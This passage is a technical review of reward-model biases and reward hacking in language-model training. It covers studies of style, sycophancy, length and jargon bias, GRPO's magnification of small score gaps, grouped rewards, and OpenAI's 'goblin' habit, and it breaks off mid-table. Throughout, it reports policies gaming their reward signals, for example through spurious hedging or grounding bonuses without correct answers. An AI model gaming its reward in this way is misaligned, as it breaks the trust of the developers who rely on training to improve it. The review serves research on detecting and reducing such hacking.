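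| Size of margin | Style term with standard deviation 0.2 | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16% | 35% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 17% | 33% |
| 1 | under 0.1% | 3% | 19% |
| 1.7 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 6% |

A weak style term can reverse rankings only at the bottom of the intermediate range. The view can explain many margins of 1 or more only if the style term varies at least half as much as quality does. The main empirical question is therefore how large the style term is in real reward models.

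### Rewriting an answer twice

Long answers may also be more thorough, so comparing their average score with that of short answers isn't a reliable way to estimate w. A language model can instead be asked to rewrite an answer so that only one attribute changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, show why a single rewrite isn't enough. They gave GPT-4o a film review that was full of typing errors and began with a vowel, and asked it to make the review begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the errors, and the reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that the reward model penalises opening vowels.

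To correct for this, GPT-4o rewrote the new version so that it began with a vowel again. The score stayed at −5.6, so the vowel had no effect. The method averages the score differences between each rewritten answer and its own rewrite. This estimate is unbiased if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and their effect simply adds to the rest of the score. The quality-plus-style formula makes a similar assumption, which would fail if, for example, a reward model favoured lists in recipes but penalised them in poems.

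Rewriting a scientific paper can raise the score an AI reviewer gives it, whatever the purpose of the rewrite. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), rewrites that changed the rhetoric about evidence raised the average presentation score of low-rated papers by 0.19 points when the change was positive and by 0.25 points when it was negative.

When Reber and colleagues applied the double rewrite to several leading reward models of the time, length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. They conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

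### The same rewritten answers, judged by models and people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewrites to compare reward models with people. The study covered five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o produced two answers to each of 100 queries, one with the feature amplified and one without it. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then scored the pairs with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset.

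The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. Disagreement was lowest for structure, at 12.6 per cent, and above 50 per cent for jargon and vagueness. The reward models chose the longer answer 60.1 per cent of the time, compared with 33.7 per cent for people. They chose the answer with more jargon 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.9 per cent for people. The correlation between a feature and the choice, averaged over the five features, was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

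The training data offer a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5 per cent of the time when only one answer was structured. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. A network that could detect only structure would fit these labels with a margin of log(65.5/34.5), or 0.64, and one that could detect only jargon would fit them with a margin of 0.18. The first value lies inside the intermediate range and the second at its lower edge, as expected under the style view. But if structured answers tend to be better in other ways, a real network could learn a much smaller weight for structure itself.

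Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases by retraining. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and left that answer labelled as rejected. Average conflict fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from two features.

| Feature | Change in conflict (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Agreement among annotators |
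|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 | 71.9% |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 | 80.7% |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 | 77.3% |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 | 74.1% |
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 | 85.7% |

In the last column, a unanimous panel counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75 per cent on this measure, so agreement on length and sycophancy was no better than chance. The comparison is rough because annotators could also declare a tie. Some of the conflict on those features must come from noise in the human votes. Agreement was highest for vagueness, but the researchers annotated that feature themselves because the questions required expert knowledge.

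The rewrites also changed content, not just style. In one sample pair about the benefits of exercise, the longer version adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. A vague answer is arguably worse in substance because it leaves out specifics, so a reward model that scores it higher has made an error about quality.

The study, like Land and Bikel's audit, counts which answer wins but not by how much, so the 39.4 per cent could come mostly from tiny margins, intermediate ones or confident mistakes.

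### Shifts in the margin itself

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, among work on stylistic cues, to measuring how far those cues move margins. Liu, Miao and colleagues rewrote the chosen answer in each training pair using fixed rules that neutralise formatting, verbosity, tone or stock phrases, and left the rejected answer unchanged. They measured the shift as |m − m′|, where m and m′ are the margins before and after the rewrite, and counted a flip when m′ was negative. Several kinds of surface change produced large shifts and a noticeable number of flips in an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

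If the original margin favoured the chosen answer, a shift can flip the preference only if it is larger than that margin. But Liu, Miao and colleagues grouped their pairs by sensitivity to the rewrites, not by original margin, so their results don't show whether sensitive pairs cluster at intermediate margins. Plotting the average shift against the original margin would be a simple way to find out.

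They used the shifts to give sensitive pairs less weight during training. Accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose from 41.3 to 50.0 per cent with a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter model. Land and Bikel's audit makes these gains harder to interpret, since many keys in the hard chat subset favour answers that are too short to be useful. When the researchers measured sensitivity only once, before training, accuracy fell to 38.5 per cent, probably because the untrained model had not yet learned the shortcuts it would later rely on.

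### Biases that yield to a linear correction

Developers have known about length bias for years, and many have tried to train it away. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined the length bias that remained in five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one built on DeBERTa.

They also tested a correction that needs no retraining. It acts on the hidden state h, the list of numbers from which a reward model computes its score. The researchers averaged h over answers with a feature and over answers without it, and scaled the difference to a direction p of length 1. They then removed that direction from every hidden state:

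h′ = h − (p·h)p.

If the feature affects the score along a single direction, this brings its weight w close to zero.

| Bias | Already known? | Finding | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Yes | The DeBERTa model favours verbose answers, while several newer models penalise them | Narrows the gap |
| Expressions of doubt | Yes | Accuracy falls by 22.6 per cent on average when the correct answer begins "I'm not entirely sure" | Reduces the penalty in all five models |
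| Position | No | Accuracy depends on where the correct option appears in a list, with deviations of 2 to 28 per cent | Reduces the differences in three models |
| Sycophancy | Yes | Models side with a user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases, on questions they otherwise get right | Cannot reduce wrong agreement without other costs, such as less agreement with correct users |
| Resemblance to a particular language model's writing | No | Correlations with the score average about 0.1 and reach 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models | Fein and colleagues argue that a simple linear correction cannot work |

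The length result comes from school mathematics problems, each with a correct solution of about 170 words, a padded version of that solution of about 480 words and a wrong solution of about 180 words. Several of the newer models ranked the correct solution above the wrong one less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to avoid a preference for long answers and evidently overcorrected, making w negative. A reward model can thus have a style term without favouring length.

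In a separate test, Fein and colleagues generated 64 answers to each of 512 prompts and measured the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt. Its absolute value averaged 0.10 over the five reward models, and the correction reduced it to 0.04. In the normal model above, a correlation of 0.10 arises when the style term has a standard deviation of 0.2. Length would then reverse the ranking in about one in six pairs with a margin of 0.2, and in hardly any with a margin above 0.5. This is evidence that length alone does not explain most intermediate margins. Several surface features together could still have a larger effect, and the effect of length could be strong on some prompts but cancel out on average.

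The correlation with a particular language model's writing is harder to apply to margins because Fein and colleagues calculated it over answers to many different prompts. Some of it may come from differences in average scores between prompts, which don't affect margins. Answers that resemble a strong language model's writing may also simply be better.

On RewardBench 2, the corrections generally narrowed the average margin between chosen and rejected answers, while accuracy hardly changed (from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent for the length correction). The narrowing is consistent with surface features having inflated the margins, but removing any direction that the score depends on tends to shrink margins, even if that direction carries information about quality.

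A correction for one bias may also redirect training towards another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, 2026) proves that such a correction can match a successful one on every score computed from the test data. In one RLHF experiment, a length penalty shortened the policy's answers but made the policy overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

### Describing a reward model in words

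Tests for particular features can find only the biases that researchers think to look for. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGO, an OpenAI method for a more open-ended search. A language model writes a rubric in plain English, and an LLM judge uses it to compare pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning then favours rubrics that bring the judge's preference probabilities close to the reward model's.

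ARGO was applied to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for the first model rewards concrete results such as code or lists "even if minor inaccuracies" are present. It also includes an apparent preference for a confident tone and for accepting the user's premise rather than questioning it. The rubric for the expert model puts more weight on accuracy and following instructions, and it penalises invented details and long menus of options. The two groups saw different prompts and answers, so comparing the rubrics doesn't isolate a difference in taste.

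For the first model, the final rubrics reproduced about 76 per cent of the reward model's choices on new pairs. The choices they missed may well include many with small margins, because of how ARGO measures the mismatch between the judge and the reward model. If the judge gives answer A a 40 per cent chance, the penalty is 0.08 when the reward model's probability is 60 per cent and 0.81 when it is 98 per cent. A rubric can therefore score well by matching the reward model's confident choices, even if it does poorly on the rest. Sodhi and colleagues don't break down agreement by margin, so their rubrics show that tone affects the scores but not at which margins it matters most.

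### Paraphrases, citations and length-matched pairs

If style drove most choices, rewording the answers should change those choices. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase every answer in their benchmark, keeping the meaning but changing the vocabulary and sentence structure. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, within the margin of error of about 3 points.

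The benchmark contains 2,830 pairs in which one answer meets a particular user's stated needs and the other avoids them. Human annotators rated both answers highly for general quality, but gave them about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs. The quality-plus-style formula predicts that style matters little when answers differ this much in substance. But the reward models were not given the users' profiles and picked the right answer only 60 to 68 per cent of the time, so many pairs may have been close for the models. To that extent, the result does count against the style view.

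The paraphrasing test has three limitations. Accuracy can stay the same even when many choices change, provided that as many become right as become wrong. Paraphrasing both answers the same way also leaves differences in length and layout largely intact, and most research on stylistic bias concerns those features. Finally, the right and wrong answers already differed in style. Simple classifiers that saw only stylistic statistics, such as sentence length and punctuation, could identify the right answer up to 65 per cent of the time after training on similar pairs. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that style is a weak guide to the right answer, but the reward models were about as accurate as these classifiers.

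Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied scientific question answering in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. They analysed 12,249 pairs of answers with citations, using a regression that separated the effects of length, content and several citation properties. Gemma and Qwen, two general language models acting as judges, strongly favoured longer answers, but Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained to compare answers, showed a negligible preference for length.

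The same model reacted strongly to another surface feature, the number of citations. An increase of one standard deviation in an answer's citations, relative to the other answer, lowered the model's chance of choosing it by 12.8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for human experts. The absence of length bias in a model is therefore weak evidence that style doesn't affect it. Skywork-Critic-70B names a winner without producing scores, so the study has no margins to examine.

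Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, argue that the features that fool reward models are not isolated surface cues. They built 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a flawed one, most of them on law, policy and compliance. In the pairs on those subjects, the flawed answer kept the length and structure of the good one but had a specific fault, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. Eight reward models preferred the good answer in 68 to 84 per cent of test pairs on average. Some did far worse on particular faults, and one chose the good answer only 21 per cent of the time when the flawed answer omitted the caveats.

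For each kind of fault, the researchers found the direction in the hidden state that separated flawed from good answers in the pairs that fooled the model. They also estimated a general style direction from the longest and shortest good answers. The fault and style directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 (1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones). Accuracy on the targeted faults fell by 0.8 percentage points when the researchers removed the style direction alone, rose by 5.3 when they removed only the part of the fault direction that did not overlap with style, and rose by 16.7 when they removed the whole fault direction.

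Liu, Bo and colleagues conclude that style and specific faults interact, but the experiment doesn't require that explanation. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so the contributions of different directions add up. Removing a combined direction is a different edit from removing each of its parts, and can have a larger effect even in a purely linear model. Because the answers were matched in length, a style direction based on long and short answers was also unlikely to help much. Still, the benchmark shows that reward models can score worse answers higher when length and layout are nearly equal, so a confident-looking error in the score doesn't necessarily come from formatting.

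### When style is a legitimate preference

Readers often have good reasons to care about style. A numbered list makes a repair easier to follow, and a short answer saves time. Suppose w* is the weight that careful users would themselves give to a feature. The spurious part of the margin is then only

(w − w*)(s_A − s_B).

For structure, w and w* seem to be close. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people favoured structured answers about as often as the reward models did. Retraining against structure raised the estimated conflict with people from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent, although this increase could be due to chance. Setting every style weight to zero would probably make the scores worse.

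The right weight for a stylistic feature also depends on the prompt and the reader. Numbered points suit a recipe better than a letter of condolence, and the personal needs in Ma and colleagues' benchmark differ between users. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators also disagree about verbosity, so a weight for length that is right for the population as a whole can still give the wrong ranking for many individual pairs.

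Popularity is not a sufficient test either, because people may like a confident tone even though it is useful only when the answer is correct. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model should score a direct answer above a hedged one if the direct answer is right, and below it if the direct answer is wrong. The appropriate weight for confidence then depends on the answer's substance, and a reward model can apply it only if it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

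What the annotators were judging also matters. Sodhi and colleagues describe a reward model trained on people's comparisons of how web pages look. It scored a page with some broken buttons above another page because the first had a stronger layout. That preference would be legitimate in a visual design contest but a poor signal for training a language model to build pages that work.

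## The view that reward hacking works through small score differences

A reward model's slight bonus for bullet points does little harm when a developer uses the model only to choose between two finished answers, because the bonus changes the choice only when the answers are nearly equal. During training, the same bonus applies to thousands of prompts, and each time it moves the policy a little further towards bullet points. On this view, reward hacking comes mainly from small score differences between equally good answers, rather than from rare answers with wildly inflated scores.

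The view holds only if training responds strongly to small score differences and those differences favour the same features often enough for a policy to learn them.

### How GRPO magnifies small gaps

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is one of the most widely used algorithms for this kind of training. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, often eight, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then gives each answer an advantage,

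A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / spread of the group,

where the spread is the standard deviation of the scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

| Group | Scores | After subtracting the mean | After dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equally good answers | 2.00, 2.02, 2.04, 2.06 | −0.03, −0.01, 0.01, 0.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
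| Gaps a hundred times larger | 2, 4, 6, 8 | −3, −1, 1, 3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Three good answers and a bad one | 2.00, 2.02, 2.04, −3.00 | 1.24, 1.26, 1.28, −3.77 | 0.57, 0.58, 0.59, −1.73 |

The first two groups have identical advantages. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a gap of 0.06 means that 51.5 per cent of people would prefer the best answer to the worst, and a gap of 6 means 99.8 per cent, but GRPO pushes the policy equally hard in both cases. In a group of two answers, the advantages are always −1 and 1, so only the sign of the margin matters. (The exact figures depend on how one estimates the spread. With the version in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), which divides by n − 1 instead of n, they would be about ±1.16 and ±0.39.)

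The gap of 0.04 between the answers scored 2.00 and 2.04 counts almost a hundred times as much in the first group as in the third, because the bad answer in the third group widens the spread. Small gaps are therefore magnified most on prompts where all the policy's answers are about equally good. Such prompts probably become more common as the policy improves.

Dividing by the spread can also undo a developer's efforts to shrink a bias. If answers are equally good, their scores differ only by the style term w·s, and

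A_i = (w·s_i − w·mean(s)) / (w·spread(s)) = (s_i − mean(s)) / spread(s)

for any positive w. Cutting a bonus for bullet points from 0.6 to 0.06 changes nothing on these prompts. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) describes work by Wang on the same cancellation in groups where every answer fails, so that only a hand-written bonus separates them. Training could collapse as a result, and either removing the division or discarding those groups could prevent it.

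A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The four close answers then have advantages between −0.03 and 0.03, a hundredth of those in the second group. Each prompt influences training in proportion to how far apart its scores are.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain why leaving out the division by the scores' standard deviation should help with learned rewards. They model each score as a true value plus noise with variance τ², so the variance of the scores is roughly the variance of the true values plus τ². When the true values hardly differ, nearly all of the variance is noise, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that noise up to the size of a real signal.

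They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with a learned reward model. Removing the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge, from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 61.1 to 68.1 per cent, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The division made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics. These results fit the explanation, but they measure general quality and don't show that the original policy was hacking its reward. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) claims that this does happen in image generators, because near-identical scores turn into large "illusory" advantages and the generator over-optimises for them.

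Random noise would mostly average out over thousands of prompts, whereas a consistent bonus keeps pushing in the same direction. It can do so even without the division. The policy that maximises the usual objective, average score minus β times the drift from the reference model, multiplies the original odds between two answers by

e^(score gap / β).

With β = 0.05, a gap of 0.06 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by about 3.3. With β = 0.01, the factor is about 400. Real training usually stops well short of this maximum, so the formula gives the eventual effect of a small gap, not how quickly training produces it.

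### Telling better answers apart and leaving equal ones alone

*Discretizing Reward Models*, a June 2026 paper by Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, is the fullest defence of the view. It starts from a gap in how researchers evaluate reward models. The best models agree with the answer key on 94 per cent of RewardBench and 84 per cent of RewardBench 2. But nearly all the items in both are built on the assumption that one answer is better, so these benchmarks can't show how a reward model scores two equally good answers.

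The paper sorts the possible answers to a prompt into a limited number of quality classes, u, and treats any score gap below a tolerance ε as a tie. Two quantities then describe the reward model:

Discriminative ability D(ε) = P(r_A > r_B + ε, given that A is better)

Specificity S(ε) = P(|r_A − r_B| ≤ ε, given that A and B are equally good).

Oversensitivity is 1 − S(ε). With a tolerance of zero, accuracy over all pairs is the average of D and S, weighted by the shares of unequal and equal pairs. Continuous scores almost never tie exactly, so S is close to zero. If 40 per cent of pairs are equally good, a reward model that ranks every unequal pair correctly is still only about 60 per cent accurate.

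The paper's example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Six of the eight candidate answers are correct, because the tournament has singles and doubles champions. Skywork V1 gives Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, −1.3 and Robert Farah, a men's doubles champion, −19.3. Jack Sock, who didn't win a title that year, scores −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score. With a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83.3 per cent and a specificity of 25 per cent. The figures for ArmoRM, another reward model, are 58.3 and 18.7 per cent, with a tolerance suited to its much smaller score scale.

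Barbora Strýcová and Hsieh Su-wei won the women's doubles together, but their names score −1.7 and −8.2. Taken at face value, this gap of 6.5 means that 99.8 per cent of people would rather read Strýcová's name than Hsieh's. People might reasonably prefer Djokovic to either of them, since a singles champion is arguably the more natural answer, but that would not explain the gap between the two partners. Djokovic and Strýcová are 0.4 apart, an intermediate margin. Equally good answers can evidently differ in score by any amount, so "small" describes the difference in quality better than the difference in score.

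### Why a tolerance can't fix the raw scores

Developers might hope to solve the problem by ignoring gaps below some tolerance. Viswanathan and colleagues show how far this can go in a simple model, where

r = s·u + d + η.

Here s is the distance between the average scores of neighbouring quality classes, d is a constant for the prompt, and η is a spurious component spread uniformly between −s/2 and s/2. Because η is never large enough to put a worse answer above a better one, the reward model has perfect accuracy on ordinary benchmarks.

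Now measure gaps in units of s. For two answers in the same class, the gap is the difference between two uniform variables, which follows a triangular distribution from −1 to 1. The chance that its size exceeds ε is (1 − ε)², so

S(ε) = 1 − (1 − ε)² = ε(2 − ε).

For answers in neighbouring classes, the same triangle is centred on 1. The gap falls below ε with probability ε²/2, so

D(ε) = 1 − ε²/2.

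The average of the two is ½ + ε − ¾ε². Its slope, 1 − 3ε/2, is zero at ε = 2/3, where the average reaches its maximum of 5/6.

| Tolerance ε | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59% |
| 1/3 | 94% | 56% | 75% |
| 2/3 | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

The optimum is 2/3 because gaps of that size are equally common between equally good answers and between answers one class apart. A gap of 0.5 is twice as common between equally good answers, but it occurs in both kinds of pair, so no rule based on the gap alone can always tell the two apart.

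The scores contain enough information to separate good answers from bad ones. If there are only two classes, a threshold halfway between them puts every good answer on one side and every bad one on the other. Replacing scores above the threshold with 1 and scores below it with 0 then gives perfect discriminative ability and perfect specificity. Two answers whose scores differ by 0.5 count as equal if they are on the same side of the threshold and unequal otherwise. However, this method requires knowing the threshold for each prompt.

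With normally distributed noise, some mistakes are unavoidable. If the noise has a standard deviation of half the distance between classes, the midpoint threshold has a discriminative ability of 71 per cent and a specificity of 73 per cent. Raw scores with no tolerance have a discriminative ability of 92 per cent. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the threshold still has a higher average of the two measures than any tolerance below one class width, though the advantage can be very small. This ranking weights both kinds of error equally, so a developer who cares more about recognising better answers might choose differently.

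### Grouping scores by Monte Carlo dropout

In practice, Viswanathan and colleagues find groups using Monte Carlo dropout. They run the reward model on each answer four times, randomly switching off 2 per cent of the network's units each time, and measure how much the score varies. They then treat each answer's score as a normal distribution, as the mean-variance reward model does, and calculate the probability that two answers' scores differ by less than a chosen threshold Δ.

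The algorithm puts answers in the same group only if this probability is above a second threshold for every pair in the group. It ranks the groups by average score and assigns them consecutive whole numbers, which become the rewards for all the answers in each group. In the example of four close answers, all four would probably be in one group, so their advantages would be exactly zero. The extra work lengthened GRPO training by about 15 per cent.

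The researchers chose both thresholds using 13 prompts they wrote and labelled themselves. For the two Skywork models, Δ is 10. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a margin of 10 implies a preference probability of 99.995 per cent, so the method can group two answers even when their raw scores imply that one is almost certain to be preferred. This grouping removes most intermediate margins along with much larger ones. Any benefit from it is evidence that raw gaps are unreliable, but not that the gaps between 0.2 and 1.7 are the source of the problem.

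A threshold of 10 also wouldn't fix the Wimbledon scores. If the scores vary little between dropout passes, the method would probably group Farah and his doubles partner with the two wrong answers and put Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in a higher group.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested four reward models on the Ties part of RewardBench 2, where prompts can have several correct answers. They rescaled the scores for each prompt and treated differences below 10 per cent of the spread as ties. The table gives percentages before and after this grouping. The last column shows the share of prompts on which every correct answer scores above every wrong one.

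| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average of the two | All correct answers above all wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 70.8 → 74.9 | 99.0 → 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.7 → 73.2 | 88.2 → 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 69.2 → 80.6 | 83.3 → 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 64.4 → 70.7 | 68.6 → 36.3 |

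The average improves for all four models, but the last column falls steeply because a single tie between a right and a wrong answer counts as a failure for the whole prompt. Averaging the four dropout passes alone didn't help, so the improvement comes from the grouping. The modest gain for Skywork V1 is uncertain, because an appendix that varies the number of passes lists an average of 70.9 for the same default setting, almost the same as for the raw scores.

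*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps the continuous scores and estimates how far the reward model's weights would have to change before an answer's advantage switched from positive to negative. If that distance is tiny, a slight change to the reward model could make training discourage the answer instead of reinforcing it.

### A planted bias for hedging

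Two training experiments test whether oversensitivity does harm. In the first, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw, a preference for hedging. Most of the preference pairs contrasted an answer that followed the user's instructions with one that did not, written in the same style. The rest taught the flaw by contrasting a confident answer with an equally correct one full of words such as "possibly" and "maybe". These pairs made up 10 per cent of the data for one reward model and 20 per cent for another.

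Policies trained on the raw scores at first followed instructions better and then got worse. With 20 per cent spurious pairs, hedging came to dominate the answers. One policy eventually answered a riddle with "You could be a Casino possibly" and kept adding "possibly". With 10 per cent, performance still declined, but the hedging was less obviously excessive. Policies trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept following instructions. Clipping extreme scores worked well in the 10 per cent condition but failed badly in the 20 per cent condition.

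This shows that a policy can learn a spurious preference from a reward model whose training data mostly concerned something else, but not that the preference produced only small score differences. Every pair that differed in hedging favoured the hedged answer, so the labels set no upper limit on the score bonus for hedging, and the share of spurious pairs mainly affects how fast the reward model learns that bonus. The paper doesn't report the margin between hedged and confident versions of the same answer, which would show how large the preference was.

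### Twenty-four training comparisons

The second experiment used the four public reward models without any planted bias. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, half from ordinary chatbot conversations and half from instruction-following and mathematics datasets. They tested the policies on IFEval (following precise instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics), with two values of β and three runs per condition. This gave 24 comparisons between raw and grouped scores (four reward models, three tests and two values of β). By the paper's count, grouping was better in ten and made no significant difference in the other fourteen.

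The results on MATH illustrate the pattern, with standard deviations over the three runs. The untrained model scores 47.2.

| Reward model | β = 0.01, raw | β = 0.01, grouped | β = 0.05, raw | β = 0.05, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
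| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

Grouping helped most with GRM and ArmoRM, where training on the raw scores could leave the policy much worse than it was before training. Even then, grouping often only limited the damage. With Skywork V2, the raw scores did little damage, and the grouped scores did worse than the raw ones in both conditions.

The drop from 51.6 to 33.4 counts as "no significant difference" only because the standard deviation is so large. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute it to a single failed run, in which the policy answered the worked examples in the test prompt instead of the actual question. The same failure affected runs with raw scores, so grouping may not have caused it. But three runs per condition are too few to establish whether grouping makes such failures more or less likely.

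These results all come from one base model and one training algorithm, GRPO. The algorithm matters because its division by the spread of scores is what magnifies small gaps. Comparing grouped scores with raw scores without the division would best isolate the effect. Grouping also produces more ties and therefore fewer updates, so part of its benefit could come from changing the policy less. Comparing policies that had drifted equally far from the original model would separate the two explanations.

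### OpenAI's goblins

A consistent preference can spread far in ordinary product development. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. A stronger rise followed with GPT-5.4.

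The goblin mentions clustered in answers to users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, an option with instructions for the model to be playful and enthusiastic. These answers made up 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions, almost 80 times as many per answer as in other responses. The instruction to be playful explains part of the difference.

OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal intended to encourage the Nerdy personality gave the outputs with those words higher scores in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited. The reward applied only to samples with the Nerdy instruction, but as mentions of the creatures rose in those samples, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instruction.

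OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewarded a playful style, some rewarded answers mentioned creatures such as goblins, and developers reused model outputs as examples for later training. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, its coding tool.

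The case supports the claim that training amplifies consistent preferences between otherwise comparable answers. A goblin in a metaphor rarely makes an answer less correct, so the rest of the reward would do little to discourage it. However, the case does not show how small the preference was. The 76.2 per cent figure is how often creature outputs scored higher, and OpenAI gives no figures for the size of the gaps. OpenAI's summary mentions "particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors, which fits a large bonus at least as well as a slight one. Reusing outputs as training data would also amplify a habit whatever the size of the original gap.

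### Partial credit for wrong answers

Graded rewards can mislead a policy even without a learned reward model. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward was a weighted sum of partial credit for words that overlapped with the correct answer, a bonus for using words from the retrieved passages, and penalties for excessive searching, repeated searches and malformed tool calls.

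An overlap score, which averages precision and recall, can give partial credit to answers that are not quite right. If the correct answer is "Paris" and the model writes "Paris Texas", the overlap score is 0.67, while exact-match accuracy is zero. Exact-match accuracy on separate questions fell from 26.8 per cent at training step 500 to 19.9 per cent at step 1,000, even though the reward was then about 0.50. About 88 per cent of answers were still grounded in the retrieved passages.

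Verma blames the structure of the reward. The policy received the grounding bonus whether or not its answer was correct, so it could get reward for appearing to research carefully without finding the right answer. Changing the weights would only have changed where the problem appeared. The solution was to multiply the additional terms by f·σ(f), where f is the overlap score. This factor is 0 when f = 0, 0.31 when f = 0.5 and 0.73 when f = 1, so a completely wrong answer no longer gets any reward from those terms.

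As in the hedging experiment, an easy secondary goal displaced the main one. The case is weak evidence about small score gaps, because the policy could have been receiving large bonuses. Verma still generally recommends graded rewards, because right-or-wrong rewards often give a whole group of answers the same score, which leaves no direction for improvement.

### Why ignoring fine distinctions does not rule out hacking

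If small gaps cause the trouble, a coarser reward might seem safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that coarseness offers no such guarantee. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J(π) < J(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′),

where J is a policy's average reward under the proxy and J* is its average under the true reward. Moving from π to π′ then looks like progress but makes things worse. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the same definition to language models.

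Their main theorem covers policies that choose at random among possible actions, as language models do when they sample answers. A pair of non-constant reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically. With three possible answers to a prompt, for example, every policy is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for always giving one of the answers. Each function's average reward rises in a fixed direction across the triangle. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ even slightly, some change in policy raises one and lowers the other.

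Suppose three answers are truly worth 0, 1 and 3, and a coarse reward merges the upper two, giving them 0, 1 and 1.

| Policy | True average | Coarse average |
|---|---|---|
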